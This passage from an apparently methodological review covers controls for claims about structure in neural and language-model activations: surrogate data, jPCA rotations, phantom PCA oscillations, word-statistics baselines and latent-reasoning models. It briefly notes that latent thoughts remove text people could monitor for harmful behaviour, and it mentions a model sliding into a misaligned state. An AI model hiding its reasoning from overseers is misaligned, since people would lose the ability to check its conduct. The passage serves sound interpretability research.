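| Tensor maximum entropy surrogates | Means, and covariance across time, across units and across conditions | The pattern needs more than these separate covariances |

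To make an autoregressive surrogate, the analyst fits a linear rule to the real series and then runs the rule with new noise. Climate researchers needed a control like this because a slowly varying random series often appears to contain cycles. In *Monte Carlo SSA*, Smith blames slow progress on a lack of tests against anything but white noise, which has equal power at every frequency. A shuffled series is white noise, so a shuffle test has the same weakness. Smith instead compares a suspected oscillation with "coloured" noise, whose power varies with frequency, like that of an autoregressive series.

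Phase randomisation starts from the fact that any series of $T$ steps is a sum of waves:

$$x_t = \bar{x} + \sum_k a_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k t}{T} + \varphi_k\right)$$

The analyst keeps the amplitudes $a_k$ and draws the phases $\varphi_k$ at random. If one treats the end of the series as joined to its beginning, the correlation between steps a given distance apart depends only on the amplitudes, so the surrogate has the same correlations as the original. For activations with many dimensions, the analyst shifts the phases of all dimensions by the same random amount at each frequency, which also preserves the correlations between dimensions.

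This method is poorly suited to written solutions. A solution starts with the problem and ends with the answer, so its statistics are unlikely to be the same throughout, and its end doesn't match its start. A solution of 12 sentences also has only five phases to randomise.

A null model can also preserve too much. The surrogates should have every ordinary property that might explain the finding, but they must lack the finding itself. Phase randomisation preserves the strength of a real rhythm, so it can't be used to test whether a rhythm exists. In several dimensions, the fitted rule $x_{t+1} = A x_t$ plus noise can itself produce rotation, so an autoregressive series is a reasonable null model for a claim about discrete states but a poor one for a claim about rotation.

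### Surrogates with three kinds of covariance

Neuroscientists often record many neurons over time under several conditions, such as reaches in different directions. These data have simple regularities. Each neuron's activity changes smoothly, many neurons rise and fall together, and similar movements produce similar activity. In *Structure in neural population recordings* (2017), Elsayed and Cunningham ask whether a pattern across the population is only an expected by-product of these regularities. Shuffling the data can't test this, because it destroys the regularities along with the pattern.

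Their method, tensor maximum entropy, looks for a probability distribution whose means and whose covariances across time, neurons and conditions match those of the data. Many distributions do. The method picks the one with the highest entropy, which is the one that adds the least further structure. With the means subtracted, it has the form

$$\log p(X) = -\tfrac12\Big[\sum_{t,t'} A_{tt'}\, X_t\!\cdot\! X_{t'} + \sum_{n,n'} B_{nn'}\, X_n\!\cdot\! X_{n'} + \sum_{c,c'} C_{cc'}\, X_c\!\cdot\! X_{c'}\Big] + \text{const}$$

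Here $X_t$ is all the data at time $t$, $X_n$ all the data from neuron $n$ and $X_c$ all the data in condition $c$. The dot multiplies matching entries and adds the products. The analyst numerically fits symmetric matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ so that the expected covariances match the measured ones, then draws as many surrogate datasets as needed.

No term in the formula depends on which of two neurons comes first in time, so the covariance between neuron 1 now and neuron 2 a moment later equals the covariance between neuron 2 now and neuron 1 a moment later. On average, then, no neuron in the surrogates leads another. A rotation requires such a lead, since a point circles in a plane when one coordinate follows the other by a quarter of a cycle.

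### Rotations in motor cortex

In 2012 Churchland and colleagues reported that activity in the motor cortex of monkeys rotates while they reach for a target. Their method, jPCA, reduces the recordings to six principal components and fits the rule

$$\dot{x} = Mx, \qquad M^\top = -M$$

where $\dot{x}$ is the rate of change of $x$. The condition on $M$ makes $x^\top M x$ zero, so the rule can turn $x$ around the origin but never move it closer or further away. The fit's $R^2$ then measures how much of the change is rotation. Many researchers took the rotations as a sign that motor cortex generates movements through its own recurrent connections.

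Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (2021), in *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, tested this with artificial networks that returned a simulated arm to its place after a push, using feedback from its joints and muscles. The rotational fit to the 500 units of the output layer had an $R^2$ of 0.55, significantly higher than the median of 0.27 for tensor maximum entropy surrogates ($p = 0.001$). In recordings from monkeys doing a similar task, the fit to 553 neurons in motor cortex had an $R^2$ of 0.41, which was also significant. But the $R^2$ was 0.49 for 219 neurons in somatosensory and parietal cortex, areas that process sensation from the body.

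Kalidindi and colleagues then trained networks with no recurrent connections. These networks can only pass on changes that arrive from outside, yet their activity still rotated, with an $R^2$ of 0.43 on the pushing task ($p = 0.02$) and 0.46 on a reaching task ($p = 0.01$). The rotation came from the arm's movement. A joint's velocity changes before its position does, and that lag is enough to make a plot of one against the other turn in a circle. The surrogate test had correctly shown that the rotations went beyond the simple covariances, but it could not identify their source.

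Lebedev and colleagues (2019) made a similar criticism earlier, in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*. They obtained rotations from arbitrary simulations that did not resemble motor cortex in any important way, and concluded that jPCA mostly illustrates lags between neurons. The surrogates lack these lags, so a significant result is good evidence of consistent lags, but calling it a mechanism requires further support.

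Stavisky, Willett and colleagues (2019), in *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech*, write that jPCA does not spuriously find rotations, while Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, cite Lebedev and colleagues for the opposite view. A median $R^2$ of 0.27 on surrogates suggests that jPCA will find some rotation in almost any smooth data, and that an $R^2$ means little without the surrogates' $R^2$ as a baseline. Significance can also mislead. When Kalidindi and colleagues' network tracked a target moving at constant speed, the $R^2$ was only 0.13 but still significant, because surrogates built from those data also had less rotation.

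### Too few signals

Kalidindi and colleagues also wanted to know whether the muscles' activity rotated, but the simulated arm had only six muscles, and they found the surrogate test unreliable with fewer than 30 signals. Rotations in the full neural population were significant, but the test could no longer distinguish them from chance when the researchers sampled only as many neurons as there were muscle or joint signals.

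They therefore dropped the surrogates for this question and compared the muscles with 1,000 random samples of neurons, each with as many neurons as there were muscles. Muscle activity fitted a rotation far worse than these samples did ($R^2 = 0.02$, $p < 0.001$), so the small number of muscles did not explain why their activity lacked rotation.

The speech study has a similar problem. Stavisky and colleagues recorded from the hand area of motor cortex in two people with paralysis who could still speak. In one participant, rotation explained 61% of the moment-to-moment change in the leading six components, significantly more than in 1,000 surrogate datasets. In the other it explained 15%, which was not significant. The researchers attribute the difference to the second participant's older electrodes, which picked up much weaker activity during speech. The negative result is therefore poor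 evidence that the rotations were absent.

Interpretability researchers usually compress activations to a few dimensions before studying their dynamics, which leaves well below 30 signals. They could instead generate surrogates for the full activations and repeat the compression on each one, which would also include the encoder's contribution in the null result. The method also requires every condition to have the same time points, so solutions of different lengths would first need a common scale, such as relative position.

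The nearest precedent for claims about lasting states is *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* (Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues, 2020), which studied monkeys' decisions about offers of juice for holding their gaze still for several seconds. The directions in neural activity that represented the offer and the choice stayed stable while they were relevant to the task, then changed abruptly. Smooth activity would look stable for a while anyway, so the researchers tested whether the directions were more stable than the activity's dimensionality and smoothness alone would produce, and found that they were. A claim that reasoning models have persistent states needs the same comparison.

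### Oscillations that come from PCA

Cycles in a plot of principal components can also come from PCA itself. *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) showed that PCA produces oscillating components from data that don't oscillate, provided the data are smooth or consist of shifted copies of a signal. Most recordings over time have at least one of these properties.

The reason lies in what PCA does to a sequence of vectors $h_1, \dots, h_n$. Once the analyst has subtracted their mean, the time course of each component is an eigenvector of the matrix of similarities $h_t \cdot h_{t'}$ between steps. In a smooth stationary series, the similarity depends only on how far apart the two steps are, so it is some function $g(t-t')$. If such a matrix acts on a wave, then away from the ends of the series the result is the same wave at a different size:

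$$\sum_{t'} g(t-t')\cos(\omega t') = \hat g(\omega)\cos(\omega t)$$

The components are therefore waves, whatever the data look like. When the series is smooth, slow waves have the largest $\hat g$, so they are the leading components. The first component follows the slowest swing in the data, because neighbouring steps move together. The next must be uncorrelated with it and as slow as possible, so it changes direction once more, and each later component adds another change. Dyer and Kording compare this to a low-pass filter, which discards fast changes and leaves slow waves.

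Random shifts have the same effect, because averaging over many of them also leaves similarities that depend only on distance. In a blog post, Konstantin (2012) built a signal of 250 numbers from 50 random levels, each held for five steps, and made 1,000 copies with random shifts. PCA of the copies gave smooth sine waves, even though the original signal was close to a series of discrete states, with sudden jumps between levels.

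For a random walk, in which every step is independent of the last, the waves have an exact form. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, show that the position along component $k$ after $t$ of $n$ steps is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda_k}{n}}\,\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right)$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the component's eigenvalue. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched this closely. Plotting one component against another gives a Lissajous curve, the figure that two combined oscillations trace. With the leading two components it is a parabola, since $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$. A reader would see a path that starts in one corner, turns around exactly halfway and ends in the neighbouring corner at the same height, and might well describe it as two phases with a transition. The picture would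 also seem to capture most of the data. The eigenvalues fall off roughly as $1/k^2$, so the two components account for about 76% of the variance of a walk that has no preferred direction at all.

Shinn also found that ordinary cross-validation doesn't detect these oscillations. New data from the same source are just as smooth, so they produce the same oscillations.

### The same artefact in neural networks

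This artefact can appear in several places in a transformer. The forum post *the purposeful drunkard* discusses plots of activations from layer to layer. Each layer adds its output to a running sum, so the sum can behave like a random walk through the layers. The post points out that a PCA plot of a random walk will look patterned even though the walk reveals no pattern in how the layers process the data.

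Training is another slow process. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses PCA to track a small transformer's behaviour across saved checkpoints, and some of the paths have turning points that might mark a change in what the network is learning. The paper acknowledges that a random walk would have turning points too, and treats the trend as meaningful only because the network's loss on unfamiliar data shows the same trend. That is a good reason, because the loss is calculated without PCA. A turn in a Lissajous-like curve is not itself evidence that the network's learning changed at that point, though it may have.

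*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) trains a network to predict properties of atomic nuclei and examines the components of the vectors it learns for each number of protons. In phantom oscillations, every component has its own frequency, and lower frequencies explain more variance. The learned vectors have a different pattern, including a split between even and odd numbers. Smoothness can't explain that split, because a quantity that alternates at every step is as far from smooth as possible. The slower periodic patterns in the same vectors are harder to judge by eye, and comparing them with surrogates of equal smoothness would help.

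The risk for studies of reasoning depends on which data the analyst runs PCA on. With one long solution, or an average over many, the components are fitted to a single path and can follow its slow swings. With thousands of separate solutions together, a direction that follows the drift of one will explain little of the variance in the others, so the components are less likely to be waves. A common trend from the start of a solution to its end can still dominate them. The simplest check is to replace each solution's activations with a random walk or a phase-randomised copy, repeat the PCA and see whether the curves remain.

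### Testing discrete states against drift

A shuffle test compares states with nothing, when the serious competitor is continuous change. The autoregressive series shows how much this matters. Suppose an analyst predicts the next value from the current state alone, with the cuts between states in the best places:

| What the prediction uses | Variance of the next value explained |
|---|---|
| Nothing (as after shuffling) | 0% |
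| Which of two states | 52% |
| Which of four states | 71% |
| Which of eight states | 78% |
| The exact current value | 81% |

Two states explain half of the variance, which is well above the zero for shuffled data but below the 81% for a single straight line. Adding states makes the prediction almost as good as the line's but never better, because the states record the value only coarsely.

On real activations, the analyst would fit a switching model and a continuous model to some of the solutions and compute the likelihood each model assigns to the rest. Held-out likelihood automatically penalises unnecessary states, because they fit noise that doesn't recur. The analyst should hold out whole solutions, since neighbouring sentences are so alike that a model could do well on a sentence because it was fitted to the one before it. A fair comparison also needs a strong continuous model. A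 single linear rule is a start, but a rule that uses several earlier steps, or a smooth nonlinear rule, may capture much of what the regimes seemed to explain.

Changing the number of fitted states also helps show whether the states are well separated. If they are, the boundaries between them should stay roughly in place as states are added, with the spare states subdividing existing ones. In the autoregressive series, the boundaries move. The best cut is at zero with two states, but the cuts are at −0.61 and 0.61 with three, and at −0.98, 0 and 0.98 with four. Boundaries that stay the same across random seeds are weaker evidence of separate states, because an optimiser may cut the same smooth curve in the same places every time.

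The checks above don't show how often the whole procedure goes wrong. To estimate this, researchers can simulate data from both the fitted switching model and the fitted continuous model, matching the number and lengths of solutions in the real data, and run the full analysis on each simulated dataset. Finding states in the real data means little if the procedure also finds them in most simulations from the continuous model, which has none, and a negative result means little if the procedure misses them in most simulations from the switching model.

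### Steps and ramps in single neurons

Neuroscientists have had this argument about neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region involved in decisions about where to look. While a monkey judges which way a cloud of dots is moving, the average firing rate of many of these neurons climbs gradually. This average can't show that each neuron accumulates evidence, which was the usual interpretation, because the average over trials would also climb gradually if a neuron jumped from a low rate to a high one at a random moment in each trial.

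Latimer, Yates and colleagues therefore fitted both descriptions to spikes from single trials in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making* (2015). In one model the firing rate drifts noisily up or down until it reaches a limit, and in the other it jumps once. The jump model fitted most neurons better.

Four years later, Zoltowski, Latimer and colleagues, a group that overlapped with the original one, tried stronger versions of both models in *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons during Decision-Making*. The stepping model still did better with more realistic assumptions about spike timing. They then changed the ramping model so that a neuron could have a baseline firing rate above zero and its rate could level off as the ramp rose. These modest changes have nothing to do with whether decisions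 happen in steps, but with them the ramping model accounted for about as many neurons as the stepping model. Many of the fitted ramps were also so noisy that they hardly differed from jumps.

So the early conclusion depended partly on a limitation of the continuous model, and the later work suggests that the two descriptions may be too similar to tell apart for many neurons. The same could easily happen with activations. A switching model that fits better than one linear rule has outperformed only the simplest continuous model, and a nonlinear rule with no discrete states might fit just as well.

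### Tests in studies of language-model reasoning

Research on reasoning models has mostly used the easier of these tests. Harrasse and colleagues compared their regimes with shuffled sentences and a single linear rule, but not with autoregressive surrogates, phase-randomised surrogates or a continuous nonlinear model. Gupta and Kumar found that regimes matched phases of reasoning poorly, but this doesn't establish that the activations drift continuously, because the regimes could be real and correspond to something other than those phases.

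Carson's switching model, in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, came before both. It treats the sequence of sentence activations as a drifting, noisy path, like that of a particle in physics. Across eight models and seven benchmarks, a 40-dimensional projection captured about half of the variance. Carson first argued for regimes because a single linear rule left clustered errors, and settled on four.

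Clustered errors rule out a single linear rule with Gaussian noise, which would have left one cloud. But they would also appear if sentences came in a few kinds, such as equations and explanations, that the linear rule misjudged in different ways. A curved rule could produce them too, because a straight line fitted to a curve errs in one direction in the middle and in the other at the ends. The clusters also can't show that a regime lasts from one sentence to the next, because shuffling the order of the errors would leave the clusters unchanged.

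Carson mainly uses the model to simulate reasoning with little compute and to study how it goes wrong, for example when a language model slides into a misaligned state. Regimes can serve that purpose if they approximate the path well, even if the network has no such states. Interpreting the regimes as real modes of the network would require the harder comparisons. Carson's four regimes would be a convenient place to start, since there are few enough to check whether the boundaries stay in the same place when a fifth is added.

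## Structure that follows from the statistics of text

If a pattern is missing from random networks, survives a change of encoder and has nothing to do with correctness, then it is really in the activations and comes from training. It may still reflect little more than which words tend to appear near each other in the training text. A network trained to predict words will pick up such regularities for months, places or animals even if it never does anything with calendars, maps or biology. Comparison with a random network can't rule this out, because a random network hasn't learned the regularities either.

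### Why the months form a circle

Several studies have found that language models arrange the months on a circle, in calendar order. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace this circle to word counts. They begin with word embeddings, which are simple models that give each word one fixed vector and learn only from how often pairs of words appear close together. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ together and $P_i$ is the overall frequency of word $i$, the relevant quantity is

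$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

Each entry of the matrix is zero if its two words are independent and positive if they co-occur more often than chance. Earlier work showed that training a word embedding roughly amounts to finding the matrix's leading eigenvectors and scaling each by the square root of its eigenvalue.

Now assume that the entry for two months depends only on the interval between them, so that April and June have the same entry as December and February. Each row of the 12 × 12 matrix for the months is then the row above it shifted by one place. Such a matrix is called circulant, and its eigenvectors are always waves. To see this, number the months from 0 to 11, write $c_d$ for the entry of two months $d$ apart, and try the wave $\cos(\theta m)$ with $\theta = 2\pi k/12$ for a whole number $k$. The months $d$ steps before and after month $j$ together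 contribute

$$c_d\,[\cos\theta(j+d)+\cos\theta(j-d)] = 2c_d\cos(\theta d)\cos(\theta j)$$

Every term contains the factor $\cos(\theta j)$, so the matrix returns the same wave multiplied by

$$\lambda_k = c_0 + 2\sum_{d=1}^{5} c_d\cos(\theta d) + c_6\cos(6\theta)$$

The sine wave with the same $k$ has the same eigenvalue, so the waves come in pairs. As an invented example, let the entries start at 1 and halve with each month of separation:

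| Cycles per year ($k$) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue | 2.95 | 1.98 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

The wave with $k=0$ has the same value for every month and disappears when the analyst subtracts the mean. The leading pair that remains has one cycle per year and gives month $j$ the coordinates

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2\lambda_1}{12}}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{2\pi j}{12},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi j}{12}\Big)$$

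On the first two components, the twelve months lie on a circle of radius 0.575, 30 degrees apart and in calendar order. These two components account for 44% of the variance. The next two each rise and fall twice a year, and plotting one of them as height bends the circle into a saddle. Researchers had also reported this shape in language models.

PCA produces phantom oscillations from a smooth series for the same mathematical reason, with time steps in place of words. The circle accurately shows how similar the months' vectors are, but the derivation does not explain how a model would move around it, for example to count forward three months from November.

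Real text fits the assumption well. Karkada and colleagues counted pairs of words up to 16 apart in English Wikipedia, using the 25,000 most common words. The statistics for pairs of months depended mainly on the interval between the months and fell off roughly exponentially as it grew. The resulting word embeddings formed the predicted circle, and so did activations from the language model Gemma 2 2B for prompts such as "The month of the year is April". In the word embeddings, "May" was out of place because it is also a verb, so they excluded it when computing the principal components.

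### Years and places

Years don't wrap around, but their entries also fall off exponentially with the number of years between them, apart from a constant that drops out of PCA, so they have the same pattern of similarity as the steps of an autoregressive series. The components are again waves, though not with whole numbers of cycles, and plotting one against another gives Lissajous curves. The Wikipedia embeddings for 1700 to 2020 follow the predicted curves, with kinks at the two world wars. So many articles discuss the wars that those years stand out from their neighbours.

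This also explains why a linear probe can read the year from a vector. The probe adds up wave-shaped components to approximate a straight line. Karkada and colleagues prove that in one dimension the squared error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of components. Word counts alone would therefore let a probe predict dates from a few dozen components.

For geography, the researchers tested the 48 contiguous US states, although the paper's abstract mentions cities. States don't lie on a regular grid, so they computed the eigenvectors numerically from a matrix whose entries fall off exponentially with distance. The leading components vary slowly across the map. The first ones separate one side of the country from the other, and later ones distinguish smaller regions. Word embeddings, a text-embedding model and Gemma show similar maps. The researchers judged this agreement by eye,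 and for Gemma they dropped the largest component because it mainly separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest. Their theory predicts the relative sizes of the components better than their absolute sizes.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the argument beyond circles and lines to arrangements that follow from other symmetries. It derives a spherical arrangement of celestial objects that researchers had found in large language models.

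### Deleting the link between months

The circle that months form in word embeddings does not require neighbouring months to appear together in text. Karkada and colleagues describe their test of this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they actually edited the co-occurrence matrix, setting every entry between two months to zero, the value for independent words. They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for the 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the similarities between their vectors closely matched the original values of the edited entries.

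The explanation is that many other words also depend on the season. "December" and "January" both appear near "ski", while "August" appears near "beach". Suppose each word $i$ has a favourite time of year $t_i$ and becomes more common around it:

$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,[1+g(t-t_i)]$$

The function $g$ peaks at zero and averages to zero over the year. If words depend on each other only through the season, averaging over the year gives

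$$P(i,j) = P(i)\,P(j)\,[1+K(t_i-t_j)]$$

where $K$ depends only on how far apart the two favourite times are. The symmetry that the circulant derivation had to assume now follows from a hidden variable, the time of year, and applies to all seasonal words.

With many seasonal words, deleting the months' entries from $M$ barely changes the leading eigenvectors. All entries of $M$ lie between −2 and 2, so setting 144 of them to zero can't shift any eigenvalue by more than 24, while the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves, and the gaps between them, grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. The limited number of dimensions also matters, because an exact factorisation would reproduce the zeros, while a compressed one keeps the broad seasonal pattern and fills in the deleted entries.

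When the researchers checked this with much smaller matrices, ten seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not. They had picked the seasonal words by how strongly their vectors varied with the calendar order of the months, and words picked at random reduced the error more slowly. The result is therefore weaker evidence than the test with the full vocabulary, which involved no such selection.

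The claim that the circle comes from months appearing together is therefore wrong or at least incomplete, because direct co-occurrence would be enough to produce the circle but isn't necessary. The result does not weaken the broader claim that word statistics cause the circle, since the matrix still contained the months' co-occurrences with other words. But it makes deleting text a poor control. An analyst who removed every sentence with two months from a training corpus, and still found a circle in the trained network, might conclude that the network had learned the calendar by reasoning, even though a word embedding can produce the circle without reasoning or direct co-occurrence between months. Karkada and colleagues did not retrain a language model on altered text, and removing real sentences would also change the months' co-occurrence with all the other words in those sentences.

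### Hierarchies of concepts

Language models also seem to organise concepts into hierarchies, in which an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. Park and colleagues explained this structure by its function. They described the vector for "bird" as the vector for "animal" plus a part at right angles to it, which would let a model turn a bird into a fish without making it any less an animal. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) obtains nearly the same geometry from word counts.

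They used English Wikipedia from November 2023 and took the hierarchy from WordNet. The average entry of $M$ fell with the number of links $d$ between two words in the WordNet tree, and the fitted curve was

$$f(d) = 1.967\,e^{-1.235\,d}$$

Each extra link cuts the average by about 71%. For a regular tree with any positive, decreasing curve, Nava and Wyart prove that the components that split the tree are ordered from coarse to fine. For example, "flower" and "tree" are two links apart, as are "bird" and "fish", and either plant is four links from either animal. The fitted curve gives 1.967 for a word with itself, 0.166 at two links and 0.014 at four. The component that separates plants from animals has an eigenvalue of $1.967+0.166-2(0.014) \approx 2.11$, while the one that separates flowers from trees has $1.967-0.166 \approx 1.80$. The broad split comes first because the value for two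 words on the same side of it adds to its eigenvalue.

To test the prediction, they sampled trees of 15 words, up to 5,000 for each root word, and measured the overlap between the predicted and observed leading components. The overlap was clearly higher than with shuffled words, both in word embeddings and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B, which are the weights the model uses to score each possible next token. In activations from the middle layers of Gemma and a small Llama model, the overlap was much weaker, though still higher than with shuffled words. The co-occurrence account therefore has much better support for output vectors than for middle-layer activations.

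Nava and Wyart also built vectors from the fitted curve alone, without a language model, and found the same nearly right-angled parts that Park and colleagues had reported. The right angles are therefore not evidence for a special mechanism. Nava and Wyart also conclude that function does not drive the geometry, but their results can't establish this, because co-occurrence may be enough to produce a structure that a language model has other reasons to learn.

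### Gains that word counts stop predicting

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) report seemingly contrary evidence in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*. They trained small models from scratch on transcripts of conversations with children, which include notes about the scene. Each word had two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so a model had to learn that "book" in the notes corresponds to "book" in speech. For 100 nouns, they measured how much the log probability of the spoken word increased when the scene contained the matching object instead of another one.

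In transformers and in Mamba-2, a different architecture, this gain kept growing during training. At each checkpoint, the researchers measured how well the number of training passages containing both of a word's tokens predicted the word's gain. The $R^2$ rose sharply at first, then fell while the gain continued to grow. In the LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, the $R^2$ rose steadily but there was little gain. Wu and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence explains the early learning in transformers but not all of the later learning.

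A falling $R^2$ is ambiguous, though, because it can occur even if the model learned every pair from co-occurrence. Suppose the gain for every word rises to the same maximum, and common pairs reach it sooner. Counts would predict the gains well halfway through training but not at all by the end, when every word has the same gain. The counts are also a weak baseline because they ignore how common each token is and any indirect links through other words. Those links were enough to restore the circle of months.

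A direct comparison would use the size of the gain. A model that knew only how often pairs of tokens co-occur would make the spoken "book" more probable by

$$\log\frac{P(\text{book spoken}\mid\text{book in scene})}{P(\text{book spoken}\mid\text{other object in scene})}$$

and the researchers could estimate this from the training text. Only a gain beyond that amount would need another explanation.

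### Word statistics as a baseline

The same comparison works for any structure in activations. The analyst computes what word statistics predict, either from the co-occurrence matrix or from ready-made word embeddings, runs the same analysis on the same items, and credits the network's own processing only with what exceeds the result. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, did this for several published findings, including the claim that language models contain maps and timelines. Linear probes had to predict the coordinates of places and the years in which historical figures died:

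| Vectors | Latitude / longitude, $R^2$ | Median error, km | Year of death, $R^2$ | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word embeddings, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged over the name | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per place or person | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B activations | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
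| Llama-2-7B activations | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

Averaged word vectors explain about half or more of the variance. Wikipedia2Vec learns vectors for whole places or people from the words and links around each article. By $R^2$, these vectors do about as well as Pythia on places and Llama on dates. Barenholtz concludes that a successful probe alone can't distinguish a model of the world from word associations.

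The size of the excess depends on the measure, however. Pythia matches the Wikipedia2Vec place vectors on $R^2$, but its median error is half as large. $R^2$ depends heavily on the largest errors, so a probe can score well by putting places in roughly the right part of the world. Predicting the average position of each place's country would give an $R^2$ of at least 0.96. Barenholtz therefore also measured how well each probe ordered places within a country. The correlation for latitude was 0.36 for Llama, 0.25 for the place vectors and 0.07 for GloVe, so Llama has some finer geographic information that the baselines lack, but not much. When tested on a continent missing from their training data, all the probes did worse than guessing the average position.

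Barenholtz recommends reporting both how large the network's advantage is and whether the network sorts in the same way but more finely, or has a different structure. The comparison is also useful for finding weak controls. Researchers who study emotions in language models have used stories that never name the emotion, so that a probe can't simply detect the word. In a replication of one such study, averaged word vectors still distinguished 12 emotions with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.88, because a story about grief uses related vocabulary even if the word "grief" never appears.

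A stricter version subtracts from the activations everything that a linear map can predict from the word vectors. For Llama, this lowered the $R^2$ for latitude from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, depending on the word vectors, while removing an equal share of variance in random directions had almost no effect. But the subtraction can also remove structure that the network computed itself. A network that had learned a real map would place French towns near one another, as the word vectors would, and the subtraction removes whatever the two have in common.

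Structure beyond the baseline isn't necessarily interesting. The component that Karkada and colleagues dropped for Gemma exceeded anything in the map of the states, but it reflected how the tokeniser splits names. Gemma's representation of "May" is a better example of structure to credit to the network. When the prompt is a single month, "May" stays off Gemma's circle in every layer. With the longer prompt, which makes clear that the word is a month, the distortion fades over successive layers. A word embedding can't do this, because it has only one vector for "May".

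Word embeddings set only a lower limit on what text statistics can explain. A language model also learns statistics of longer passages, and in a sense everything it learns from text is a statistic of text. Word embeddings are a useful baseline because they use only statistics of word pairs and involve no processing of the sentence at hand.

Studies of persistent states in reasoning models could easily apply this control by fitting the regimes to the average word vector of each sentence. These averages also change slowly, because a solution often spends several sentences on the same equation or doubt. Comparing the fits for the reasoning model's and the base model's solutions would show how much of the difference in persistence is already in the wording. The four controls in the study by Harrasse and colleagues don't test this.

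### A statistical origin doesn't rule out use

A structure can affect a model's computation even if word counts explain why training produced it, because later layers can use a pattern whatever its origin. Output vectors are the clearest case. A language model scores each token by multiplying the final activation with that token's output vector. If the vectors for "bird" and "fish" are similar, an activation that raises the score of one will tend to raise the score of the other. This similarity therefore affects the model's predictions directly, even if co-occurrence fully accounts for it.

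A model may use a circle in its activations for one computation and not for another. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) cites causal evidence that models use their circles of days and months. But *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, which has a circle of months, works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February. Word statistics would predict the circle whether or not the model uses it, so only interventions can show whether it does.

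## Matched models and interventions

Comparing a trained network with a random one can't show which part of the training produced a structure. Researchers who credit one part can use a stricter control, a second model trained on the same data in the same way but without that part. If the structure appears in both models, it doesn't depend on that part. Researchers still have to intervene on the structure to find out whether it affects the output. These interventions need controls too, because a flexible enough intervention can make a network appear to use almost any structure.

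### Reasoning without written steps

A latent reasoning model does part of its reasoning in activations instead of words. The final activation at step $t$, $h_t$, goes back into the model as its next input:

$$e_{t+1} = g(h_t)$$

Here $g$ either leaves the vector unchanged or applies a learned map. Researchers call $h_t$ a latent thought. Latent thoughts are more efficient than writing out steps, but they also remove text that people could monitor for harmful behaviour, so researchers have looked for signs of reasoning in the thoughts themselves. In a model called Coconut, they reported something like a breadth-first search, which considers every option one step away before any option two steps away. In another model, CODI, the thoughts seemed to store intermediate results.

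Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, looked for both patterns in models that lack the supposed mechanism. They started every model from GPT-2 small and trained it separately on two tasks, following links through a graph and solving arithmetic word problems:

| Model | Does each thought feed into the next? | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | Yes | Thoughts replace written steps in stages |
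| Pause model | No, learned tokens take the place of thoughts | Same stages as Coconut |
| Perturbed Coconut | Yes | Same stages, but with a 30% chance of drawing from another stage |
| CODI | Yes | Compresses written solutions into thoughts |
| Explicit model | Has no thoughts | Written solutions |
| Base GPT-2 | Has no thoughts | None beyond the original |

A test for search measured the probability each model gave, after each thought, to the nodes it could have reached by then. In a breadth-first search, the probability should first spread over several candidates and then shift towards those that lead to the target. Coconut showed this pattern, but so did the pause model, which has no feedback from one thought to the next. The perturbed Coconut has this feedback but showed the reverse, with less probability on the right nodes at greater depth. The pattern therefore seems to depend more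 on the training stages than on the feedback. The evidence comes mostly from shallow graphs, since only 182 problems had competing candidates at a depth of four, and only three at a depth of six.

The pause model may still be searching, because it solved 95.4% of the graph problems and could search within its layers instead of from one thought to the next. The control shows only that the pattern is not evidence for feedback.

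To test for a scratchpad, Aswal and colleagues decoded each thought with the model's output layer and checked whether the result matched an intermediate result in the written solution. The pause model had more matches than CODI. In Coconut and the explicit model, as in CODI, thoughts that decode to results alternated with thoughts that don't. In every model, the order of the thoughts matched the order of the written steps much less well for later steps, which one would not expect from an orderly scratchpad.

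CODI's alternation disappeared in a repeat of the experiment with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the starting model. The perturbed Coconut had fewer matches than the untrained base model, yet it was the most accurate of the models with thoughts. The amount a researcher could decode from a model's thoughts was therefore a poor guide to how well the model solved the problems.

### Removing the thoughts

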